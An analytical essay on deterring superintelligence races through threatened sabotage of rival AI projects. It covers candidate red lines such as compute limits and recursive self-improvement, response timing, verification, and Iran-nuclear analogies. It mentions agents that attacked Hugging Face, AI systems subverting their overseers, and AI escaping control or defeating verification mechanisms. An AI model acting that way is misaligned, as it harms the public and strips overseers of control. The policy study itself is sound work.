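| Declared bid for dominance | Announcing a plan to dominate others through superintelligence | All AI research without that declared aim |
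| Computing limit | Data centres or training runs above a set size | Research and commerce below that size |
| Concealment or hardening | Hiding a large project, or protecting it against other states | Open projects of any size with ordinary security |
| Start of a recursion | AI designing its successors with nobody directing the work | AI-assisted research led by people |
| Dangerous capability in tests | Building a model that passes a set test, for example of hacking | Any model that fails the test |
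| Superintelligence | Having superintelligence | Everything that comes before it |

A threat against declared bids for dominance would mainly discourage talk that makes rivals hurry. A government could evade it by keeping quiet, and it would do nothing about a careless company that had never mentioned dominance. It would also punish candour, which helps rivals judge one another's plans. Intentions still matter. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, complains that Cold War debates about nuclear policy focused on counting forces and neglected the Soviet goals that made the numbers matter. He sees a similar preference for tangible indicators in efforts to stop an Iranian bomb. By the same reasoning, declared aims are useful evidence about what a new data centre is for, even though they make a poor red line.

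A limit on computing could take effect before a loss of control or a decisive advantage was close. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Abecassis prefers to draw lines at this stage, either at the making of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres. He accepts that this would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. He wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether rather than police it once it is under way.

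The main weakness of a computing limit is that it gradually becomes less effective. Cunningham and colleagues report a rise in algorithmic efficiency that works out at about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a year from now a developer just within the limit could do what would now take a data centre 2.5 times the permitted size. To keep the limit effective, governments would have to lower it repeatedly, and data centres that were legal when built would then violate it. A limit on growth also would not prevent accidents with existing systems, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

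A line at concealment or hardening protects other states' ability to see a project and interfere with it, without restricting AI research. States would need that ability to enforce any later line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

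But security also protects AI models from criminals and terrorists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that deterrence by sabotage largely requires the main projects to be secure enough to keep their models from such groups, yet weak enough for other countries to watch and sabotage. That balance would be hard to achieve, since a gap that one country's spies can use may be open to others. Drawing the line at stronger security would also forbid the most natural response to a threat of sabotage, which is to guard against it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardens its project while refusing to negotiate, despite escalating warnings, amply confirms its belligerent intentions, but it might equally be acting out of fear.

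A line drawn at recursion would sit where the risk of losing control and the chance of a decisive advantage may both rise most sharply, and it would not cover coding assistants or most other commercial AI. But its wording is easy to evade. If recursion means that AI works with full autonomy, a company could pay someone to approve every decision without reading it and claim that people were still in charge. Abecassis also expects "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads kept rising, from 26% in August 2026 to 90% and then 99%, there might be no particular day on which recursion started.

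A line drawn at a dangerous capability depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer made it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability. Such a line could cover a cyberweapon that left nuclear deterrents intact but still let one state subdue another. It would be less useful against a project that was dangerous because nobody understood it.

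Developers might also cross a capability line by accident. As Abecassis points out, they have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and further training or better tools can make a finished model more capable. A threat cannot deter an accidental crossing, though it might persuade developers to stay well below the line. If a bad test result could lead to sabotage, a developer would also have a reason to test less thoroughly or hide the result. To avoid this, a government would need to choose the testers itself. Even then, tests would reveal what the model could do only after it existed, and by then someone might have copied it.

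### Whether there would be time to respond

A line can be clear and visible and still be useless if a rival that crosses it soon becomes unstoppable. It is useful only if

time to an irreversible outcome > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

The time to an irreversible outcome runs from when the project crosses the line. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose for illustration that a government needs four weeks to detect the crossing, three to decide what to do and three to act, or ten in total. Suppose also that nobody could stop a superintelligence's owner once it had existed for two weeks, and that a project would cross the computing limit a year before it started a recursion.

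| Line | Time available if the recursion lasts 6 weeks | Result | Time available if it lasts a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 2 weeks | 8 weeks too late | 2 weeks | 8 weeks too late |
| Start of a recursion | 8 weeks | 2 weeks too late | 54 weeks | 44 weeks to spare |
| Computing limit | 60 weeks | 50 weeks to spare | 106 weeks | 96 weeks to spare |

The usefulness of the recursion line depends almost entirely on how long a recursion lasts. The government would have to detect a six-week recursion within two weeks, but could take 11 months to detect a year-long one and still act in time. The computing limit leaves enough time in both cases, but only on the assumption that a project must cross it a year earlier. A country that already had enough chips for a recursion would never cross it.

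These calculations concern a rival that keeps control of its AI and becomes dominant at the end, but it could lose control much earlier. Suppose a year-long recursion produces ten generations of AI, one roughly every five weeks, and each has a 2% chance of a serious fault that its developers miss. A government that stopped the project after ten weeks would prevent the last eight generations, but the first two would already have carried a combined risk of about 4%. A threat tied to recursion can therefore limit the risk of an accident, but only a threat tied to an earlier stage could avoid it.

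Warnings also take time. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate in steps, beginning with milder interference, so that a rival can back down before anyone does serious damage. If a government added four such steps of three weeks each, it would need 22 weeks instead of ten. A year-long recursion would leave enough time for this. In a six-week recursion, the government would have to start with its most severe measure or do without the warnings.

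Nuclear states can wait for the other side to act because they can retaliate afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model to ask whether the same could be true of an AI race. In its nuclear comparison, a first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the opponent's weapons before it can reply, D is the damage from its reply, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 1, D is 100 and the strike has an even chance of success, the gain must exceed 102 to justify the strike. If the chance of success is only 10%, the gain must exceed 910. A state whose weapons would survive a first strike therefore faces less risk in waiting. If it could not retaliate, D would be zero, and with an even chance of success any gain above 2 would justify the strike.

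*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a laggard in the AI race would be defenceless as soon as its rival had an AGI that worked as intended, because the rival would dominate it in every field. If the AGI did not work as intended, both would be ruined, and punishing the leader would add nothing to its losses. On these assumptions, a threat to punish the leader only after it has built AGI would not deter it. If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals would probably survive even a superintelligence, the first assumption is wrong, and a laggard could still deter its rival from trying to conquer it. It could not deter an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

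### Whether a recursion is too late to serve as a line

Abecassis thinks the recursion line would probably fail the timing test, because responding once a developer has deployed AI capable of recursion is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". He borrows the term "breakout" from nuclear policy, where it means a rapid move from permitted activity to a weapon. A company might use thousands of AI agents to write ordinary software, which is acceptable, and then have the same agents develop a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. He argues that the step from one to the other is so short that no government could realistically watch closely enough or respond fast enough.

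He also considers drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible. This does not solve the problem, because AI usually improves at many things together. A developer that trains a model to program better will probably make it better at AI research too, intentionally or not. A line against AI that could automate AI research would therefore have to cover most frontier models.

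Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. How long it takes depends partly on how much work remains when it starts. If superintelligence were ten years away at today's pace, a recursion could reach it in six weeks only if research became about 87 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, AI that did its share of the work 100 times faster could achieve this only if the work it could not speed up took less than 0.2% of research time. Experiments and training runs take far more than that today. If superintelligence were one year away at today's pace, research would need to be only about nine times as fast, and the same AI could achieve that even if it could not speed up a tenth of the work.

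Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore probably right if recursion starts soon and has a long way to go. Gradual automation favours Abecassis's view, because a company could make most of the progress towards superintelligence while people were still nominally in charge. A state that relied on the recursion line would then need to define it by something that changes before research is fully autonomous, such as the share of research that AI leads or the speed at which models improve. Both are hard to measure from outside, and neither has an obvious threshold.

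Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, states could add earlier lines with wider safety margins, once inspections and other forms of openness allowed them to enforce finer distinctions. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand such openness. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it cannot see, and it could see the activity only after the threat had produced inspections. He thinks a state could get around this by threatening other assets until its rival admitted inspectors, but he considers this close to blackmail and expects states to resist it.

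This circularity is less of a problem for a line that states can already partly observe. A government could first demand inspections of large data centres, then use what it learned to define a later line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) casts doubt on whether outsiders can reliably follow a rival's progress even now. If they cannot, the government would have to start with construction sites and chip purchases rather than anything inside a laboratory.

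### Whether a line needs to be precise

The third part of the reply is that a deterrent does not need an exact line. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Courts likewise use inexact words such as "reasonable", while tax law, with its exact rules, is notoriously fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague to guide anybody, but they believe that governments could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks. If all else failed, an early act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

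The example of cyberattacks is not a close match. No country needs to attack an American power station in its ordinary business, so countries can easily stay far from that line. AI companies move closer to the recursion line every time they automate another part of their research, and they make money by doing so. If the line is vague, they have a reason to test where it is. Courts can use vague words because a judge eventually decides what they mean, but no judge would rule on an AI project before another country sabotaged it.

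American policy on Taiwan is another well-known case of ambiguity, but there the line is fairly clear. As Abecassis describes it, the United States leaves its response uncertain, but everybody understands that a large-scale Chinese attack on the island would cross the line. A state could likewise say plainly that it would not tolerate a recursion and leave open how it would respond. Its rival would then know what to avoid without being able to calculate the consequences of doing it.

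A government can interpret a vague promise narrowly. In the 1960s, Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador to Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced. On that reading, Israel could keep its promise and still build a bomb. A government could read a promise not to start a "fully autonomous" recursion just as narrowly.

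### The case for waiting

An early line is more likely to leave enough time, but it also covers much harmless activity. Hospitals, banks and universities use the same chips as frontier laboratories, and companies build data centres mainly to serve customers. A state that treated every large new data centre as a step towards dominance would be threatening ordinary commerce. Some of these projects already exist, so demanding their closure would be compellence rather than deterrence.

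Rivals would also often cross a limit set early in development. Suppose that 50 projects exceed a computing limit over a decade but only two ever start a recursion, and that each act of sabotage has a 5% chance of leading to war. A government that enforced the computing limit every time would run a 92% risk of at least one war, while one that waited for the recursions would run a risk of about 10%. The government could instead ignore most of the crossings, but its threat would then deter less. If punishment meant a loss of 100 for a rival and the government punished only one crossing in ten, the expected loss from crossing would be 10, and any rival that hoped to gain more than that would go ahead.

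Governments learned something similar from Iran. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* warns that constantly shifting lines gravely damage the credibility of those who draw them. In 2019, the year after the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, CSIS's *Seeing Red in Trump’s Iran Strategy* judged that Iran's actions so far did not deserve a red line or the military response that could follow, and interpreted them as a search for leverage against American sanctions. An early step in AI development could have a similarly limited purpose.

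The best reason for a late line, though, is that the rival is more likely to believe the threat. The rough rule for preventive attacks implies that a government might need to be at least 46% sure that a nuclear-armed rival's project would end in domination or disaster before an attack made sense. It could hardly be that sure about a new data centre, as the rival would know, but it might well be about a superintelligence that was nearly complete. The government's allies and public would also understand the reason for an attack, and by waiting it would have avoided attacking projects that stalled. If its nuclear deterrent still worked, the government might even have months or years to respond after the line was crossed.

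For this reason, a threat tends to become more credible as the line moves later, but the time to respond shrinks. If a recursion is short, there may be no stage at which a threat of serious sabotage is both believable and early enough. A milder response requires much less certainty. Suppose the feared loss is 100, and a restriction on chip sales has a 10% chance of stopping the project, with an expected loss of 0.1 from retaliation. The restriction would then be justified if the government thought the chance that the project is dangerous was just over 1%. A government could respond to the crossing of an early line with trade restrictions or a demand for inspections, and reserve sabotage for a recursion.

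Such a sequence resembles the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, but it ties each step to a stage of development instead of starting the whole ladder when a rival crosses a single line. One drawback is that a rival might accept the early responses as a tolerable consequence of continuing, and conclude from their mildness that the later ones would be mild too.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

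The main prohibition in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, applies at a late stage of development. The treaty forbids most countries to make or acquire nuclear weapons but allows them to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. These can include enriching uranium, which makes fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its timing test is much like the one for AI. It aims to detect a diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month, because a state could turn that material into bomb parts in days or weeks.

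This combination of a late prohibition and early monitoring allowed much disagreement about Iran, which claims a right to enrich uranium. In *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, Hymans and Gratias compare President Obama's red line, "no Iranian nuclear weapon", with that of the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, "no Iranian nuclear weapons capability". They trace the disagreement to a technical judgement. Netanyahu's position assumes that a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, is practically the same as a bomb, because its owner would not need a test explosion.

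Governments would face a similar judgement about AI. If a recursion would produce superintelligence in six weeks, starting one is practically the same as having superintelligence, and Netanyahu's reasoning applies. If the recursion would take years and might fail, Obama's distinction makes more sense.

The time between the stages can also change while the line stays where it is. In October 2012, *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh 2012) cited an estimate that Iran was as little as two to four months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. By December 2021 the figure was probably as short as one month, according to *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller 2021). A government that needed ten weeks to respond to a dash for weapons-grade uranium would probably have had time in 2012 but not in 2021. Similarly, a recursion line could become outdated as ordinary AI tools improve and leave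 less work for the recursion to do.

Brewer and Miller estimated that Iran would need another year or two to turn the uranium into a weapon that a missile could deliver. Although that delay seems to favour drawing the line late, inspectors did not track this later work, so it would have been much harder to detect and stop. Outsiders could see the enrichment, but enriched uranium has peaceful uses, and the work that was unambiguously for a weapon was mostly hidden. AI presents the same difficulty, because outsiders can see a data centre long before they can tell what its computers are doing. Levite and Dalton write in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that the ambiguity of the nuclear threshold leaves intelligence officers and policymakers little room for failure, because they have to establish the exact state of each piece a weapon needs.

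For years the United States said little about what would trigger an attack. Brewer and Miller note that every president since George W. Bush had said all options were open, and that Washington could safely be vague while Iran was many months or years from having the material for a bomb. Singh argued that clear red lines would help diplomacy and prevent conflict rather than lead automatically to war, and noted that Iran had proceeded carefully despite its bluster. In August 2024, *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha 2024) was still urging American policymakers to work out how to identify, declare and enforce a red line. A month earlier, US intelligence had reported activities that left Iran better placed to build a nuclear device if it chose to.

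Allies may not agree on the line either. JNS's *The US and Israel have vastly different tolerances for Iranian ambitions* quotes the Israeli analyst Raz Zimmt, who thought that Israel would reasonably treat enrichment to 90% as a red line but that the United States might wait until Iran tried to make a weapon. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, had told Congress that Iran would not have a "fielded" nuclear weapon, a line that could fall even later. A country in Iran's position has to worry about the strictest of its opponents. An AI project might likewise stay within an American line and still provoke Russia or China.

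In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States then bombed several of them, although Iran was not known to have built a weapon. In practice, Iran's pursuit of a weapon was enough to bring an attack, even though the treaty draws its line at a later stage. Hendrycks and Khoja see American action against Iran's programme as analogous to MAIM, because in both cases states act before the dangerous thing exists. The analogy is closest for an AI project in a country that, like Iran, has no nuclear weapons. China, Russia and the United States could answer an attack with a nuclear strike.

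Staying just short of a late line did not keep Iran safe. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) reports that Iranian officials at first praised their country's ability to build a bomb and visibly improved it, which seems to have helped dissuade the United States from responding more forcefully to attacks by Iran's proxies. During 2024, as the weakness of Iran's other forces became obvious, its leaders came to think that displaying the programme might invite an attack instead of deterring one. They tried to lower tensions while quietly moving closer to a weapon. A state that could start a recursion within days, but had not, might also have that leverage for a time and later become a target because of the same capability.

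The attacks also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Iran refused to let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites, presumably because it feared that the United States and Israel would use the inspectors' findings to choose targets. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project for crossing an early line could likewise lose the ability to monitor that project, and so be unable to tell whether the rival went on to start a recursion.

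## Whether rivals could tell that the line had been crossed

An AI project is hard to monitor from another country, even when nobody has attacked it and its owner isn't hiding it. A foreign government can see mostly buildings, equipment and people. To tell whether a rival is bidding for dominance or has started a recursion, it also needs to know what the software can do and what the people in charge intend to do with it.

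### What a foreign government can observe

The largest data centres are the easiest part of a project to find. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images easily reveal undeclared ones, but they do not test this claim. The claim is plausible for sites with their own power lines and cooling plants, and less so for a smaller data centre inside an ordinary industrial building.

| Sign | What a government can learn | What it still would not know |
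|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Where the project is and how large it could become | What the computers are doing |
| Power use | Roughly how much of the equipment is running | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Chip purchases | An upper limit on computing power, if there is no smuggling | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Staff movements | Which projects are gaining or losing experts | What the experts have discovered |
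| Published models | What the developer could do some months earlier | What it has not released |

A better algorithm may exist only as a few pages of code, so a government monitoring its rivals could still miss it. The purpose of a training run is just as hard to establish, since the same run could produce both a coding assistant for sale and the first system able to automate AI research.

Rivals can sometimes detect a secret project when its scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he rightly suspected that they were secretly building a bomb. A similar halt would be weaker evidence of a secret AI project, because companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

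A foreign agency could have followed both Anthropic's public models and its training compute in 2026 and still missed that the company's progress had accelerated. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that they had jumped ahead once, with Mythos, but were otherwise improving no faster than before. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so tracking compute would not have revealed the change either.

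### Missed signs and mistaken ones

In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proposers admit. He describes two kinds of mistake. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. If Washington then sabotaged the project, China might retaliate over a threat that never existed. American spies might also miss a Chinese laboratory's adoption of a powerful new model design, letting China reach superintelligence unopposed.

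Arnold thinks governments will pay too much attention to computing power, chips and data centres, and too little to algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. His example of a missed signal is DeepSeek's R1, which cost far less to develop than comparable American models. Its release surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations.

R1 is good evidence that a company can approach the frontier cheaply, but it did not leave the best American models far behind, as a bid for dominance would have to. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. Because those models differed enormously in training compute, the correlation is good reason to think that a tiny project will not beat a giant one. It is a poor guide to which of two giant projects is ahead,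 since a difference in methods could easily decide that.

Fast progress and the number of laboratories make detection even harder. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before foreign analysts understood what had happened. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone, some with several sites. He thinks monitoring is easier for China, since American companies have lax security and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but the companies are probably much harder to infiltrate and have to assist their government when it asks. China might also spread false information to look further behind than it is, since a state that seems to be losing has less reason to fear sabotage.

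Spying could make matters worse. The documents that reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence may also help the spy's country build it, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success, and so considers attacking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that rival states would misread each other's projects even without a deterrence scheme, and that MAIM at least includes inspections and talks. This fairly answers the claim that dropping MAIM would let governments see each other's projects more clearly, but it is less convincing about the consequences of a mistake. A government that has prepared sabotage and promised to use it can do more harm by acting on bad intelligence than one that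 has not, and its rival has more reason to hide its work.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose that 5% of large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that a government's analysts flag 80% of the real bids and 10% of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 would be real bids, and the analysts would flag 40 of them. They would also flag 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, or about 30%, would be real bids.

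There are far fewer than 1,000 such projects, but the calculation is the same for a single one. If the analysts flag it, the chance that it is a real bid rises from 5% to 30%. Under the rough rule for preventive attacks, 30% might be enough to justify attacking a rival that has no nuclear weapons, but not one that has them. The right figure for that rule may be lower than 30%, because a real bid can still fail.

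The government could wait for a second source. If another team, equally accurate and working from entirely different evidence, also flagged the project, the chance that it was a real bid would rise to 77%. But a government that always waited for both teams to flag a project would miss 18 of the 50 real bids instead of 10. And if both teams had relied on the same informant, the second flag would add almost no evidence.

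These figures depend on the choice of red line. Many commercial projects would cross an early line, so a smaller share of the projects that cross it are real bids for superintelligence. Fewer harmless projects would cross a late line, but the activity it forbids takes place inside computers, so analysts will probably miss more of it. The following figures are illustrative.

| Analysts look for | Real bids among the projects | Real bids they flag | Harmless projects they flag | Chance that a flagged project is real |
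|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large data centre with a suspicious purpose | 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| A large training project meant to achieve dominance | 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| A recursion | 50% | 40% | 10% | 80% |

Mistakes at an early line are common but need not do much harm. If the response to a suspicious data centre is a demand for inspections, a false alarm wastes some money and goodwill, and a government that misses a real bid may still catch it later. At the recursion line, most alarms would be right, but the analysts would miss 60% of the real bids and might not get another chance to catch them. A false alarm there could also lead to serious sabotage of a nuclear power's harmless project.

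The 5% is a guess, and no government has a record of past AI bids for dominance from which to calculate a better figure. Allies who have to decide together could therefore share all their intelligence and still disagree about what to do. Given the same flag from the same analysts, a government that started from 20% would put the chance of a real bid at 67%, while one that started from 1% would put it at 7%.

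### Whether anyone could see a recursion

A government could worry less about the base rate if it had strong evidence that a rival had automated its research. Most such evidence comes from the developers, who measure different things. Anthropic's 26% figure is the share of its research that Claude leads, while its safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress, at two years' progress in one year. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", in words quoted by The Indian Express. A foreign analyst cannot combine these into a single scale, and a company could meet any of them with people still directing the work.

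Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the available data consist mainly of capability tests, which may not reflect how much research AI does. They propose that companies and outside bodies also track how researchers spend their time, how much research spending goes on capital rather than labour, and how often AI systems subvert their overseers. Surveys of employees are a poor substitute. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

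An independent measure has existed since November 2026, when METR estimated a twofold acceleration, but it covers only Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the published version, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

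The public evidence leaves room for serious disagreement. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Ord attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from the much larger training run behind Mythos. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing the redacted evidence.

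Anthropic had trouble judging its own position. Its August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", just under its threshold. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, but the gap between that and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's October estimate. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged crossing the threshold, in a filing for its stock-market listing. A company that sells shares, unlike a secret government project, may have to disclose things that spies would struggle to establish, and foreign governments can read its filings.

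A foreign intelligence service might also obtain the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Hendrycks and colleagues think most AI companies are easy to spy on. But the service would have to interpret the evidence, which METR found difficult even with 11 weeks of access and interviews with staff. An investigation that long would come too late for a six-week recursion but could catch a year-long one in time.

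A full recursion would probably be easier to recognise than a twofold acceleration, because researchers would stop assigning tasks and checking results, and a well-placed informant could notice that. Capability tests may not help much to show when it began. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from public models, which any foreign government can test for itself.

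### How ready the remedies are

Evaluators have already worked inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's later assessment at Anthropic went deeper and ran to about 100 pages before the company's redactions. In September Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported giving them employee-like access, according to ETV Bharat.

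These evaluators would be of limited use to Beijing. METR is an American nonprofit that companies invite in. Although it takes no payment for its assessments, a Chinese official would have little reason to trust its word that a project was harmless. A foreign government would want to choose some of the evaluators, or at least check their methods, and it would have to allow something similar at home.

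Inspectors could check chips without reading any research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously verify total chip use at declared sites, partly by measuring power, heat and network traffic. It also suggests limiting the precision of the chips' calculations, which could help separate AI work from scientific computing.

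A site with 100,000 chips, for example, has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose inspectors find the chips busy all month, but the operator can show only 40 million chip-hours of customer service and 20 million of permitted training. The inspectors would ask how it used the other 12 million, which is enough to run 10,000 chips for 50 days. Such accounting would help enforce a computing limit, but it would do much less to enforce a recursion line, because an hour of computing looks the same whether a person or an AI designed the experiment.

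If inspectors could not be sure what chips were doing, the draft treaty would require the operator to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying what they are doing, but this rule could close harmless sites.

Inspectors also need to know about every site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks and draws on the IAEA's practice of verifying that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. Chips that report their own location could help. Hendrycks and colleagues think that signal delays could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and that manufacturers could add this function by updating existing security features. This would show which country a chip was in, but not what it was being used for.

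The most ambitious idea is to have an AI inspect projects on site. It would read a project's code and commands and report only whether the project was building a forbidden model, so no foreign inspector would learn its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "speculative but increasingly plausible", but Arnold objects that deterrence should not depend on tools that do not exist. Each side would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspecting AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build any verification mechanism that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

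| Means | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | How capable models are and how much AI speeds up research | Companies tried it in 2026, on their own terms |
| Location checks on chips | Which country a chip is in | Proposed, using existing security features |
| On-site accounting for chips | Whether large amounts of computing are unexplained | Drafted as treaty terms |
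| Confirming that chips are off | That a site is not training AI | Drafted as treaty terms, and technically the simplest |
| Inspection by AI | Whether a project breaks a rule, without revealing its secrets | Speculative |

In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was still urging the United States to fund much of the basic work on verification. It recommended building a fully verifiable data centre, offering prizes for verification technology and setting up research programmes. It also wanted intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing power without the other side's help, which suggests that it thought the agencies' present methods were inadequate. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes using the American dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A government that wanted to rely on inspections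 during a recursion in 2027 would have very little time to develop and test them.

### When openness would calm a rival

All these remedies would give rivals more information about each other, which does not always make them more careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when two hostile teams each know only their own capability, the chance of a disaster averages 33%. That chance rises to 90% if the teams learn that one leads by 0.1 in capability, but falls to 10% if they learn that the lead is 0.9.

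Openness should therefore calm governments that are more afraid than the facts justify. In Arnold's example of the chip stockpile, inspectors would find a cloud computing service, which would remove the reason for sabotage. Openness should also help when one side is too far ahead for the other to overtake by cutting corners, provided that the side behind does not expect to be dominated. But when hostile rivals are nearly level, detailed news of each other's progress is more likely to make both hurry.

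The effect also depends on what the inspectors disclose. If they report only that neither side has crossed an agreed line, the rivals get the reassurance they need without learning who is ahead. Test scores would show who was ahead, and details of methods would help the one behind go faster. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions, saying they would keep other developers from using the report as a road map.

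A verdict from inspectors that a rival had started a recursion would not calm anybody, even if they disclosed nothing else. It could make an attack more likely by removing the doubts that had held a government back. But without inspectors, a government might attack a harmless project because of a flag that is right only 30% of the time.

In the model, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by changing its own level of safety. States that had already agreed on a limit and on what would follow a breach could instead demand that the rival stop. News of a close race is therefore least dangerous once such an agreement is in place, so governments would do better to agree on the limit before they exchange detailed information about what their AI systems can do.

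## Whether the threat of sabotage would slow the race

A government that has chosen a red line and can see a rival approaching it must still give the rival a reason not to cross. Under MAIM, that reason is fear of sabotage. But instead of stopping, a rival that feared sabotage could switch to a slower method, protect its project, hide it, or hurry to finish before anyone attacked. Its choice would depend on how likely it thought sabotage was, and on how much worse off sabotage would leave it than stopping would.

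### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the threats as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which states use to learn how far a rival's project has got. The next rungs are covert sabotage, which sets the project back without revealing who was responsible, and then overt cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres are higher still, and the top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI. A state escalates only as far as it must, and its rival can back down at any rung.

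The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. As MIRI recalls in its essay on the scheme, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries should agree to halt frontier AI development and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. He wanted the threat to enforce a treaty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope it will lead to one.

The lower rungs matter most because a government can use them without much risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think these measures would work because large AI projects are hard to protect. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer needs to stay competitive.

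Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give some support for this. They describe five security levels, the highest of which would let a project withstand even the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. In 2025 they put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 and thought it very unlikely that they could reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. But the scale mainly concerns theft, and copying a model once is easier than stopping a project for good. They also note that few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. Companies therefore seem more vulnerable to spies than to a cyberattack that would end their work.

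### The racer's calculation

A state that is considering a bid for superintelligence has to compare stopping with the gamble of going on. Let V be what the race is worth to it if nobody interferes, S what it has left after sabotage, and H what it gets by stopping. If m is the chance of sabotage, it stops only if

(1 − m)V + mS < H

As long as V is greater than S, this is the same as

m > (V − H) / (V − S)

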